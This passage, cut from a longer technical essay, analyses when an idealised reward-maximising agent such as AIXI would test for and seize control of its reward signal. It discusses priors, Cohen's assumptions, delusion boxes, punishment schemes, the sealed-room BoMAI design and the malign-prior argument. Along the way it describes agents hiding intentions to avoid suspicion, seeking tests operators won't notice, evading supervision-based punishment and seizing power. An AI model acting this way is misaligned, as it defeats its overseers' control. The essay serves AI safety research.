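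The mechanism hypothesis can't be eliminated in the same way. Suppose the string does nothing and the reward is 0. This eliminates every program in which the string sets the cell to 1, but those programs were wrong about the display software. A mechanism program that describes the software correctly predicts the 0 and survives. If half of the mechanism hypothesis's weight was on programs in which the string works, the failed attempt reduces its weight by one bit relative to the task hypothesis. More failures with other strings could lower it further, but they can't remove the weight on programs that describe the software correctly.

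Tests can refute physical hypotheses. In this example, the mechanism hypothesis passes accurate tests because the computer does send the cell's value as the reward.

A task program that allows for mistakes is harder to eliminate than a deterministic one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that an unlikely result lowers the probability of a stochastic environment but doesn't rule it out. With a fixed error rate of 0.5 per cent, each successful intervention multiplies the odds in favour of the mechanism by about 200, which is 7.6 bits of evidence. If the task program started 450 bits ahead, 59 successes would overcome its lead.

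Those 59 successes couldn't all use the same string. A task program could add one exception, "reward is 1 after the string from question 1,001", which would cover every repetition. The exception might take 20 bits (an invented figure), leaving the program 430 bits ahead. To overcome that lead, the agent would have to find different ways of changing the cell that no short exception covers.

However, an agent that planned with the amended task program would expect a reward of 1 whenever it printed the string, so it would have a reason to keep printing it, even though it still gave very little weight to the mechanism hypothesis. Whether AIXI would print the string the first time depends on how much reward it expects from trying.

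## How much prior weight the prediction of reward seizure needs

AIXI can print the string that writes a 1 into the reward cell even if the mechanism hypothesis has only a small share of the weight, as long as the possible gain is large. The same was true of the right-hand button in the earlier example.

Among predictions of reward seizure, only Cohen's depends much on the prior. Cohen considers an agent that is still unsure where its reward comes from, and asks whether it would try to find out. Other authors start with an agent that already knows it can control its reward, and ask what it would do.

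### An agent that knows it can control its reward

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give an agent a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets it change its own inputs directly. They divide the environment into an inner environment and the box. The inner environment produces an observation, which includes the reward, and the box applies a function to this observation and passes the result to the agent. Each action has two parts: an ordinary action for the inner environment, and a program for the box to run. At the start, the box changes nothing. The inner environment can't read the box's program.

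*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses the same idea with a function that maps an inner reward to the reward the agent observes. In the question-answering example, the inner reward is the number the operator enters and the observed reward is the number in the cell. An agent that has fixed the cell at 1 has chosen the function that returns 1 for every input.

Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-maximising agent will use the box. Let P(DB) be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that uses the box can expect more than P(DB) × 1, because a box that exists can deliver a reward of 1 in every step. An agent that doesn't use it can expect less than P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1, because no environment pays more than 1. So the agent uses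 the box at the latest when

$$P(DB)>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent has to be two-thirds sure that the box exists if r̄ is 0.5, and 91 per cent sure if r̄ is 0.9. The bound never falls below one half, but it is cautious because it assumes that honest work gives a perfect reward if there is no box, and that an agent that tries to use a nonexistent box gets no reward. The agent could try the box for one step and go back to work if nothing happened, so a much lower probability might be enough.

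Ring and Orseau didn't need a lower bound on P(DB), because a footnote assumes that the agent has already explored and that P(DB) is "as high as needed". Their result is therefore about what an agent does after it has found the delusion box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that their arguments are written formally but aren't complete proofs, and that they aren't specific to AIXI. The argument about reward doesn't use program lengths, so even if the Solomonoff prior favoured the task hypothesis by a million bits, the result would still hold for any agent that had somehow overcome that bias.

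Using the box is not yet reward seizure, since an agent that can't be harmed has nothing to defend. Ring and Orseau go on to let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best policy for a reward maximiser that knows its true environment is then the same as for an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. It can pursue that goal well because it only has to overwrite the reward and can leave the rest of its observations alone. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly would have to replace the observations themselves, and would go blind. (An agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since the box's output would tell it nothing more about the inner environment.)

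*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a recent version of the argument, in which the agent again already understands where its reward is stored in memory. An agent that could overwrite that location would also need electricity and spare parts for as long as it wanted the reward to last, so it might first take control of much of the economy. Until then, it might earn ordinary rewards only to avoid suspicion.

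### An agent that starts out unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne published their version of the prediction in 2022. It rests on six assumptions, which Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea interview:

1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
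3. It has no large bias against the mechanism hypothesis in favour of the task hypothesis.
4. A test between the two costs little, according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

AIXI satisfies assumptions 1 and 2 by construction, since it considers every computable environment and explores only when it expects the information to be useful. Assumptions 5 and 6 are about whether an agent could take control of its reward and stop people from taking that control back. The prior therefore matters only through assumptions 3 and 4.

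Assumption 3 excludes only a bias so large that the agent would in effect reject the mechanism hypothesis without evidence. Assumption 4 includes the claim that a test is possible. Cohen thinks that anyone who denies Assumption 4 has a lot to prove, because they must show that no test requires a smaller sacrifice than they claim, and a very capable agent can search through a vast number of tests.

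Cohen has also estimated how likely the assumptions are to fail. He deliberately made the estimates generous to people who hope the argument fails, and warned readers not to take them as close to his real opinion. They cover extremely advanced agents run by people who make no attempt to avoid the six assumptions, and are conditional on at least ten groups running such agents. Each estimate is the probability that an assumption fails for at least a stated percentage, x, of those agents.

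| Assumption | Fails for at least | Cohen's optimistic credence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (no large bias) | 35% of agents | 25% |
| 3 | 75% of agents | 10% |
| 3 | 90% of agents | 3% |
| 4 (cheap test) | 30% of agents | 30% |
| 4 | 70% of agents | 10% |
| 4 | 90% of agents | 3% |

The first row leaves a 75 per cent chance that assumption 3 holds for more than 65 per cent of such agents. These are judgements about the agents that people will build and the settings they will put them in. We can't infer from them whether the Solomonoff prior has a large bias, because that depends on the universal machine and on the lengths of programs that nobody has written. But we can work out how many bits count as "large".

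### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose that the agent considers only the two hypotheses, giving the mechanism a probability of p and the task 1 − p. Let G be the total extra reward it would gain from control of the cell if the mechanism hypothesis is right. Let C be the reward it would lose by making the test if the task hypothesis is right. (C no longer stands for the correctness of an answer.) The test is worth making if

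$$pG>(1-p)\,C,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{C}{G}$$

If the task hypothesis is b bits ahead, the odds on the left are 2^(−b). So AIXI makes the test only if

$$b<\log_2\frac{G}{C}$$

The numbers in this example are invented, like those in the other worked examples. An agent answers hard questions and earns 0.5 per step on average. Controlling the cell would raise this by 0.5, to 1, so with 1,000,000 steps left, G is 500,000. To run the test, the agent prints the string with a wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly, so C is 1. The base-2 logarithm of 500,000 is about 18.9, so a bias of 19 bits against the mechanism is enough to stop the test.

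The agent runs the test if it assigns the mechanism hypothesis a probability slightly above 1 in 500,000. Ring and Orseau's bound for the same average reward was two-thirds. The difference comes from letting the agent return to honest work after a single failed attempt.

A longer future makes the test more attractive, but slowly.

| Steps left | Gain from control (G) | Bias that stops a test with C = 1 |
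|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 500 | 9.0 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 18.9 bits |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 28.9 bits |

Cohen gives an example in which the test isn't worth making, where an agent considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. The agent could gain at most 5, so it would make the test only if that meant giving up less than about five billionths of a reward. The same agent would give up a full reward to make the test if it had more than two billion steps left and stood to gain 0.5 in each.

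Discounting has the same effect as a short future. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, a gain of 0.5 per step adds up to no more than about 0.5/(1 − γ), however long the agent lives. With γ = 0.99 the total is 50, and a bias of 5.6 bits is enough to stop the agent from testing. With γ = 0.999 it takes 9 bits, the same as with 1,000 steps left and no discounting. To be as willing to test as an agent with a million steps left, an agent must discount by no more than a millionth per step.

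The weight of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit, but the stakes grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Doubling the agent's future therefore offsets only one more bit of bias. An agent that acted once per second for the current age of the universe would still not run the test if the bias against the mechanism were 58 bits. To overcome a bias of 450 bits, it would need about 6 × 10^135 steps.

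The description-length arguments gave one hypothesis or the other a lead of hundreds or thousands of bits, and about a million bits for the agent that sees only a chessboard. With leads that large, the stakes hardly matter. If the task program is 450 bits shorter, AIXI doesn't make a test that gives up a full reward. It is practically certain of the mechanism before testing anything if the mechanism program is shorter by the same amount. The value of the test decides the outcome only if the task program is ahead by less than about 19 bits, or a few dozen bits for an agent with an enormously long future. So under the Solomonoff prior, Cohen's argument needs the mechanism hypothesis to be simple relative to its rival, with a program at most a few dozen bits longer, unless the test gives up almost no reward.

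Evidence can offset a difference in prior weight between the two hypotheses. The operator's visible mistakes added about 45 bits of evidence per thousand questions for a program that reads the key. If the task program began 450 bits ahead, the two would be level after about 10,000 questions. The agent would find it worthwhile to test the key some 400 questions earlier, when the gap had shrunk to 19 bits. The stakes make the agent test slightly earlier, but the timing depends mostly on the prior and the rate of mistakes.

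Two refinements lower the threshold. First, p should include only the mechanism programs under which this particular string works, as in the earlier discussion of failed interventions. If those programs make up half of the hypothesis's weight, the threshold falls by one bit. Second, G should reflect the chance of keeping control, which assumptions 5 and 6 affect. An agent that gives itself one chance in a thousand of holding the cell against its operators should divide G by a thousand, and a bias of 9 bits is then enough to stop the test.

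### How cheap a test can be

Each halving of C raises the threshold by one bit, so a test that gives up a thousandth of a reward is worth running even if the prior is biased against the mechanism by up to 29 bits. If the test gave up no reward, any positive weight on the mechanism would be enough, and the Solomonoff prior gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis.

It seems plausible that the agent could run a test while giving up almost no expected reward. When it has no idea how to answer a question, for example, it expects a reward of about 0 whatever it prints, so it could print the string instead of guessing.

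But if the agent considers hypotheses with tiny weights, it must also consider programs in which the string does harm. A program in which the string fixes the cell at 0 forever may be about as long as one in which it fixes the cell at 1 forever. The possible loss then offsets much of the possible gain, and the choice depends on small differences between programs that have almost no weight. The dogmatic priors described earlier use the same kind of threat but give it far more weight.

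The expected loss from the test can also grow with the length of the agent's future. Cohen says that an agent which only changed its own reward would run a real risk of being shut down. Suppose that under the task hypothesis there is one chance in a thousand that the operators see the strange output and switch the agent off for good. With a million steps left at 0.5 per step, that adds 500 to the expected loss, and the threshold falls from 19 bits to 10. A longer future would barely raise the threshold, because the gain and the loss both grow in proportion to it, so a bias of about 10 bits stops the test however long the agent expects to run.

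Cohen would reply that a capable agent looks for a test nobody will notice, and he doubts that operators could prevent all such tests. That seems right for AIXI, since it considers every possible sequence of actions. But C is the loss that AIXI expects, and early on it may not know which tests would go unnoticed.

Some agents can't test which hypothesis is right. Cohen describes one that stops receiving rewards at some point, knows this, and tries to maximise the reward it would have received. The task and mechanism hypotheses then never make different predictions about anything it will see. If both have substantial weight, the agent maximises a weighted average of the reward predicted by the two. In the magic box example, it would direct vast resources towards both raising the number on the box and protecting a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. So an agent might seize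 its reward device without ever confirming that the device matters.

The prior weights still limit how much effort the agent puts into protecting its reward. An agent with a bias of 30 bits against the mechanism guards the camera only if doing so would achieve about a billion times more under the mechanism hypothesis than the same effort spent on the task would achieve under the task hypothesis. This could happen once the task is nearly complete. Cohen thinks an agent sure of the mechanism would work to reduce its chance of losing control from one in a million to one in ten million.

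Designers could also add exploration that does not depend on the threshold. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling as a way to mitigate AIXI's failure to learn optimal behaviour under bad priors. An agent using this method picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. It would pick a mechanism hypothesis with a 19-bit handicap about once in 500,000 draws, however much reward it would lose by testing it. It would practically never pick one with a 450-bit handicap.

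### Do trained agents pursue reward?

The threshold applies to an agent that chooses its actions to maximise expected reward. Alex Turner, drawing on conversations with Quintin Pope, argues that training with rewards needn't produce such an agent. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later understand what the button does, but it has no habit of seeking button presses. It can also foresee that pressing the button would make it care more about the button and less about rubbish, so it leaves the button alone.

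Turner's argument is mainly about algorithms that adjust an agent's behaviour directly after each reward. He agrees that AIXI maximises reward, and says it would always kill people and take over its reward signal unless the reward were something like a constant. The threshold supports only a weaker claim, because AIXI won't try this if the bias is large enough or if trying would lose it enough reward. He objects that real trained systems may not come to resemble AIXI as they improve.

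Cohen answers with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. Since it can't rely on fixed habits to score points in a new game, to do well it has to treat the score as evidence about what it should be doing, test its guesses, and act on the best one. Turner and Pope's side replied that people bring ideas about what counts as success to a new game and revise them as they play. Cohen thinks this is the same process, because if the score measures success, finding out what leads to success is finding out what leads to reward.

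Cohen adds in the interview that much of the dispute is about words. Where others would say that an agent wants to win at chess, he would say it is convinced that reward comes from winning. In his terms, Turner's robot has an enormous bias towards the task hypothesis, and assumption 3 fails for it. Cohen accepts that such agents are possible, but he objects that Turner and Pope show only that an agent will probably consider the task hypothesis, when they need to show that it will consider nothing else.

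Turner also points to evolution, which selected people for having descendants without producing people who care only about that. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent to have affected it. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can simulate such novelties and adjust the agent's behaviour before they occur.

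The video-game example is convincing for agents that must learn new goals from rewards as they go. It doesn't show how large a bias towards the intended task an agent might keep in other settings. A trained agent's bias comes from its training, and there is no reason to expect it to equal a difference in program length. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn what reward is before anyone trains them with it. He still doesn't expect reward-seeking to arise from ordinary training, and cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

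Trained agents can also err in the opposite direction. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies it in a setting with a provable limit on the reward from the exploit. Solving the task was the best policy in every layout checked, and an ideal planner with the same information would have solved it, but a standard learning algorithm settled on the exploit. It returned to solving the task only when the exploit carried a large enough penalty.

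### Punishing early attempts

Designers might try to penalize tests from the beginning. Ring and Orseau describe a case in which something like this works. An agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact has two actions, one of which deletes its code for a single step. Once the agent considers it probable enough that the action does this, it never tries the action again, so it can't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

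An anonymous AIXI specialist suggested in an online discussion that people could control AIXI in much the same way. Like parents with a child, they would give it very bad rewards whenever it started to try something dangerous, until it settled on a view of the world in which dangerous actions lead to bad rewards. The specialist called it a blessing for anyone who wants to control AIXI that it may never learn to act optimally, but expected the method to be very hard to keep up over long periods.

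In terms of the threshold, punishment raises C. To stop the test, the expected cost has to exceed G multiplied by the odds in favour of the mechanism. With G at 500,000, this gives:

| Odds against the mechanism | Expected cost needed to stop the test |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 500,000 rewards |
| 1,000 to 1 | 500 rewards |
| 500,000 to 1 | 1 reward |

The punishment needed to deter the agent is therefore smallest when the prior already gives little weight to the hypothesis that seizing the mechanism would bring reward. If the two hypotheses are equally probable, the threatened loss must be as large as everything the agent could gain.

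*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and an invented defender of AIXI, raises the same difficulty for an agent that might destroy its own hardware. The defender proposes using punishments to train the agent to stay away from danger. The critic answers that small, temporary punishments don't teach the agent to fear a large, permanent one. It may still find it rational to jump off a cliff if it suspects that a huge reward lies at the bottom. When the defender suggests punishments that grow step by step, the critic replies that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as the agent's maximum future reward.

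The critic's other objections are about supervision. The agent learns what its programmers consider dangerous, so it has no reason to avoid a danger it expects them to miss. It can also notice that the programmers' hands move towards the punishment button just before each punishment, and suspect that it won't be punished when nobody is there. A good Bayesian would test this suspicion when it got the chance.

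We can state the objection about supervision more exactly in terms of the task and mechanism hypotheses. Suppose the operator sees the agent begin to print the string, interrupts it, and presses 0. The mechanism program predicts a reward of 0 because the key has set the cell to 0. A task program also predicts 0 because the agent hasn't given a correct answer. The punishment therefore doesn't change the odds between them, however often the operator repeats it. It lowers the expected reward of attempts that the operator can see and interrupt, but the mechanism hypothesis still predicts as much reward from an unobserved attempt as before.

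Punishment could still work if the agent generalised from supervised attempts to unsupervised ones. A program that predicts punishment for every attempt may be a few bits shorter than one that predicts it only for attempts a person notices. But if the agent already needs a detailed model of the operator to predict its observations, the same model can predict what the operator will notice without making the program longer.

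Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a threat that doesn't depend on anyone watching the agent. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a very large negative reward is also possible. After a long run of high rewards, it has a lot to lose, so it avoids new schemes that could plausibly lead to the large negative reward. Whenever the reward it expects falls below a fixed level, a safe mentor takes over.

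The penalty has to be large relative to the threshold. If the mechanism hypothesis has one chance in a thousand and G is 500,000, the test has an expected gain of about 500. If the agent also assigns one chance in 10,000 to the penalty following any new scheme, the penalty has to exceed 5 million rewards to outweigh that gain. An agent with a future ten times as long would need a penalty ten times as large.

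Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent's performance approaches that of its best mentor, while it asks for help less and less often. They also prove that the agent's own policy never triggers an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has already triggered it. This rules out the agent's policy making the first unauthorised change to the reward cell only if such a change can be defined in few enough bits.

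## Short hypotheses that are neither the task nor the mechanism

The calculation of how much bias would prevent a test assumed that AIXI considers only two hypotheses about its reward. But its mixture contains every environment program that fits the history, and some of these may be shorter than either of the two. *AIXI and Existential Despair*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes programs in which reward doesn't depend on the agent's actions, or depends on something absurd.

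### Three models of an agent in a box

Christiano's agent runs on a computer in a box with an input wire, W1, and an output wire, W2. The computer is a physical object, so a simulation of the whole universe also simulates the computer and works out what it sends down W2. Christiano compares three programs:

- **Model 1:** The agent's actions set the signal on W2, physics determines everything else, and the agent receives whatever arrives on W1.
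- **Model 2:** The program ignores the agent's actions. Physics determines everything, including the signal on W2, and the agent receives whatever arrives on W1.
- **Model 3:** The same as Model 2, except that if the agent ever outputs one particular string of 19 bits, it gets a large reward on the next step.

Models 1 and 2 predict the same inputs as long as the simulated computer sends the signals that the agent really chose. Model 1 is longer because it must specify where W2 is, and when and how to set its voltage. Christiano puts the difference at about 10,000 bits, which gives Model 2 prior odds of 2^10,000 to 1.

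Model 2 resembles the mechanism hypothesis because it reads the reward off a simulated wire, but it predicts the same reward whatever the agent does. A mechanism program lets an action change the reward cell, so the two differ in what they predict about actions the agent hasn't taken.

Model 2 has no effect on AIXI's choices however much weight it has, although an agent certain of Model 2 would have no reason to prefer any action. Suppose Model 2 has a probability of 0.999999 and predicts a reward of 0.5 in the last cycle for either button. The remaining probability of 0.000001 belongs to a program in which the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. The expected reward is then 0.5000005 for the left button and 0.4999995 for the right. Model 2 contributes 0.4999995 to both, so AIXI presses the left button, just as it would if it were certain of the other program.

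One commenter concluded that Model 2's probability doesn't matter and that one might as well exclude such programs from the mixture. Christiano replied that programs only slightly longer than Model 2 do respond to the agent's actions. If the extra rule in Model 3 takes 60 bits (an invented figure), Model 3 is still 9,940 bits shorter than Model 1, so the agent outputs the string. When no reward comes, the agent has ruled out Model 3 but can try the same rule with another string. Rules about strings of up to roughly 9,900 bits would still outweigh Model 1, and the agent could never try them all. Christiano expects the real behaviour to be messier because other short programs would have more complicated effects.

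An agent that acts on Model 3 has no theory about the reward cell and no reason to defend it. Someone watching the agent print strange strings might still think it was looking for a bug that writes to the cell.

### Must a program explain the agent's actions?

Another commenter objected that AIXI's programs receive the actions as input. A program's length therefore includes the code needed to produce the observations and rewards, but not the actions.

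In joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter study, a program gains weight by predicting the agent's own choices. Suppose the agent has made 1,000 choices between two buttons. A program that treats each choice as a coin flip gives them a probability of 2^(−1,000), while a program that computes them correctly gives them a probability of 1. This shifts joint AIXI's odds by a factor of 2^1,000 towards the program that computes the choices, but doesn't change ordinary AIXI's odds.

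So ordinary AIXI doesn't penalise Model 1 for leaving the actions unexplained. But Christiano's 10,000 bits specify where the actions enter the simulated world, and Model 1 needs them even if it needs no bits to explain the actions themselves. The objection therefore doesn't remove the gap as long as Model 2 can work out the actions by simulating the computer.

No program computes AIXI's choices in general, so Model 2 has to store the choices that affect later observations, unless they happen to follow a simple pattern. A commenter gives the example of an agent wired to a repeater that returns each output as the next input. A program that can read the outputs is very short because it only has to copy them, but a program that ignores them has to reproduce the whole sequence some other way. With one unpredictable binary choice per cycle, Model 2 would lose a 10,000-bit lead after 10,000 cycles.

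Christiano asks the reader to pretend at first that a physical computer can run AIXI, though he knows it can't. His worry is about approximations of AIXI, whose choices a simulation of the hardware could reproduce. Such an agent can't completely simulate a universe that contains itself. Christiano therefore considers whether it might favour Model 1 because it can check almost all of Model 1's predictions about W2 but only a few of Model 2's, though he doubts that this would last. If the agent can watch its own hardware at work, it may see what causes the signal on W2 before the signal appears, and Model 1 then loses most of its advantage.

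Some theoretical agents could have Model 2 among their hypotheses even in the ideal case. Wyeth and Hutter describe a reflective version of AIXI whose class of environments includes machines with access to a special oracle. This agent's own choices are no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so the argument that rules out Model 2 for ordinary AIXI doesn't apply to it.

### Do opposite models cancel?

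A third commenter proposed pairing each silly model with its opposite. For every program that adds an amount to the agent's reward after the agent prints some string, another subtracts the same amount. The two seem equally complex, and if the agent prints the string and nothing happens, both are ruled out. Their effects on the agent's choices should therefore cancel.

Christiano had already compared the situation to Pascal's Wager and called complete cancellation "outlandishly unlikely". The arithmetic supports him if Model 1 is thousands of bits behind. If the program that adds reward is one bit shorter than its opposite, it has twice the weight, so the opposite cancels only half of its effect. Each hypothesis has many programs, so the total weights of the two hypotheses might be closer than that. But for Model 1 to determine what the agent does, those totals would have to be equal to within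 about one part in 2^9,940.

Limits on reward can also break the symmetry. If the agent normally gets 0.9 and the maximum is 1, a program can add only 0.1 after the string, but the opposite program can take away 0.9. If the two programs had equal weight, the agent would avoid the string. The dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter are an extreme case, because they give the program that punishes disobedience far more weight than any program that rewards it.

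Cancellation matters much less if Model 1 is not far behind. Adding Model 3's rule to Model 1 makes it 60 bits longer, which is enough to stop AIXI from running a test that would lose it a full reward. So the result depends mostly on the objection about free actions. Where that objection holds, AIXI can ignore most silly models whether or not they cancel. Otherwise the cancellation has to be precise, and nobody has given a good reason to expect it to be precise enough.

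### Reasoners inside a simulated universe

Model 3's rule is arbitrary, but short programs can also contain someone with a reason to reward one action over another. Christiano made this argument about the Solomonoff prior in 2016, and Mark Xu explained it in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

A program could simulate a simple universe for a very long time and output the contents of one place in it. Intelligent beings might evolve in that universe. If they work out that their universe has a short description, they may realise that their actions affect the predictions of anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior. They could simulate other universes, find an agent that makes important decisions with this prior, and write that agent's observations at the place they expect the program to read. The program's output would then match the agent's observations so far. When the agent faces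 a decision the beings care about, they can write something different there to influence its predictions.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule:

| Part of the program | Xu's estimate |
|---|---|
| Rule of the Game of Life | About 4 bytes |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes |
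| Instruction for which cell to read, and how often | 2 bytes |

Xu rounds the total up to perhaps 16 bytes and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The second row is the weakest. Its 8 bytes describe an 8-by-8 square of cells, and Xu supports the figure by noting that a pattern of 10 live cells can grow forever, which does not show that so small a pattern can produce intelligence. The 4 bytes for the rule also depend on choosing the most favourable programming language. The rule takes between 6 and 96 bytes of code across several languages, and a friend of Xu's judged that the 6-byte version really contains about 4. Xu justifies this choice by arguing that the beings would concentrate on agents whose universal machine makes the beings' universe simple.

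He contrasts these sizes with the information needed to identify an important decision made with the prior, which he estimates at a million bytes or more. However, the relevant comparison is with the shortest direct program for the same observations, which can also start from simple physics and produce the detail through a long simulation.

### Is the indirect program shorter?

A program could save bits by simulating one universe in order to simulate another, though this seems odd. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) quotes Wei Dai's comparison of the lengths. If both universes have the same laws of physics, the direct and indirect programs both need to include those laws. The direct program also needs the starting conditions of the agent's universe and a pointer to the agent's inputs, while the indirect program needs the starting conditions of the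 other universe and a pointer to the simulation inside it. The beings and their technology add nothing to the length because they arise from running the physics forward.

The two programs then differ mainly in their pointers. The Solomonoff prior doesn't favour data from a thinking machine over data from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a direct program needs bits to pick out a sensor attached to a robot. The indirect program can leave out many of these bits, because the beings simulate only agents that make decisions. Wyeth had rejected Christiano's argument but came to find it plausible because of this difference.

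One reviewer of Xu's essay attributes the problem to bridge rules, which connect a model of the physical world to the agent's inputs. In the question-answering example, the L bits that read the reward off the cell are part of such a rule. The indirect program also needs a bridge rule, but the beings can make it short by writing the data wherever it is easiest to read.

Xu tries to estimate how much the beings gain by being selective. If they focus on only one universe in a million to one in a billion, they can put correspondingly more effort into each, which gains them 20 to 30 bits. Caring about only one decision in a thousand gains them another 10. A gain of 40 bits means odds of about a trillion to one, but nobody has written down the starting conditions or a pointer, so an estimate of the length of either could easily be wrong by 40 bits.

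Dai also mentions that the beings could run a trillion simulations at once. The number alone doesn't help much, because picking out one simulation among a trillion takes 40 more bits. The important quantity is the share of all short pointers that lead to such a simulation.

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly for a while and then cheat without containing any instruction to cheat, because it only simulates the beings, who decide to cheat for their own reasons. Xu is replying to the common objection that such a program must be longer than one that simply predicts correctly.

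A more serious difficulty is that the beings can't find out which cell the program reads. Writing a cell's value to the output tape changes nothing in the simulated universe, so no experiment there can detect it. Xu expects them to guess that simple reading instructions are the most likely and to control many promising places at once. If the places they control account for only a thousandth of the total weight of the reading instructions for their universe, they lose about 10 bits. If the share is 2^(−500), they lose 500 bits, and the direct program probably outweighs theirs. The places that are easiest to describe may also be the hardest to control, since an instruction that starts reading at the first moment outputs a long stretch of data before any life exists.

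Wyeth lists further requirements:

- Intelligent life has to appear fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time can be long.
- The beings need enough computing power to run the simulations.
- They have to care a great deal about influencing other universes.
- The agent has to be able to work out what they want.

Wyeth also argues that the danger should fade. If the beings intervene only at moments with a short description, such moments become rarer over time, and each one that passes without an intervention counts against the hypothesis. This happens slowly, so the agent might still take the beings into account for many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice, but he sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument that it is.

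### What the beings would pay for

Xu's argument is about prediction. An environment program for AIXI must also pass the agent's actions to the beings, who can then choose rewards in response. So far, they must have given the agent the rewards it actually received. The easiest way to do this is probably to simulate its world and copy the number from its reward cell. As long as they keep doing this, the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the cell contains a 1, however the 1 got there. A successful intervention therefore favours the program containing the beings over the task program as much as it favours the mechanism program over the task program.

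The predictions differ once the beings stop copying the cell. They might care about an agent's decision to try to take control of its world. If they intervene at that point, holding the cell at 1 no longer guarantees reward. The beings also write to a physical device, but it is in another universe, and the agent can affect it only by doing what they want.

| Program | Reward depends on | What an agent certain of it would do |
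|---|---|---|
| Task | The answer | Answer correctly |
| Mechanism | The reward cell | Get a 1 into the cell and keep it there |
| Model 2 | Nothing the agent does | Anything |
| Model 3 | One string | Print the string |
| Simulated beings | The beings' choice | Whatever it expects them to reward |

David Matolcsi gives a possible example of the last row in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). Humans ask an honest prediction machine whether they will be happier with their choice in ten years if they fight a war against aliens or give in to the aliens' demands. By any ordinary calculation, they should fight. But the machine calculates that it is probably in a simulation, and that the typical simulator has values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. Such simulators would be likely to show it a satisfied president only if the humans gave in,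 so it predicts that giving in will turn out better.

Matolcsi thinks people can avoid this mistake by weighting each possibility by how much is at stake as well as by its probability. A decision in the real world may affect a large part of the universe, while the same decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects almost nothing. AIXI can't use this solution because it maximises the number on its reward channel, and a 1 from simulated beings counts as much as a 1 from the operator.

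People could lose control to such an agent even though it never tried to secure its reward cell. Matolcsi suggests that all simulators share an interest in power passing to an AI that works out what they want and serves it. An agent that expected a reward for causing this might seize a great deal of power, but it would give up the reward cell if it thought the simulators would reward it for doing so.

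### Odds are not probabilities

Comparing the task and mechanism programs gives only their relative odds. The probability of either one also depends on the weight of every other program that fits the history. In the earlier example, the mechanism program was 1,000,050 bits long and had a 450-bit advantage over the task program. If a third program of 1,000,000 bits also fits the history, the mechanism program's probability is at most about 2^(−50), or one in 10^15.

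Whether AIXI seizes the reward cell depends on the third program. If that program is like Model 2, it adds the same amount to the value of every action, and AIXI acts as though it were almost certain of the mechanism. If it rewards something incompatible with seizing the cell, it competes with the mechanism program as the task program did, but with a 50-bit lead over it. AIXI would then seize the cell only if the possible gain were about 2^50 times the reward it would give up under the third program.

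Cohen's third assumption rules out a large bias in favour of the task hypothesis but doesn't cover other rivals to the mechanism hypothesis. For his argument to hold under the Solomonoff prior, the mechanism program must also be no more than a few dozen bits longer than every program that responds to the agent's actions and gives the agent a reason to leave the cell alone.

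## Priors designed to keep weight off reachable mechanisms

If the task program leads by a few dozen bits, AIXI usually has no reason to test whether its reward comes from a device. Designers could try to build such a lead into the prior. BoMAI, an agent in a sealed room, has a prior that penalises each hypothesis for the memory it uses, including the memory needed to represent events outside the room. Value reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate prior over what its operator might value, and treats reward as evidence about those values. Neither design keeps the agent to a fixed policy by making it expect bad outcomes if it deviates, as a dogmatic prior does.

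### What the sealed room leaves open

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter introduced Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and revised its prior in 2021. At the start of each episode, the agent picks the single most probable environment program and chooses the actions that this program predicts will bring the most reward before the episode ends. If the operator opens the door early, the reward is 0 for every remaining step.

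AIXI averages over programs, so it could act on a hypothesis 19 bits behind the leading one if enough reward was at stake. BoMAI uses only the leading hypothesis, so its prior just has to keep dangerous hypotheses out of first place.

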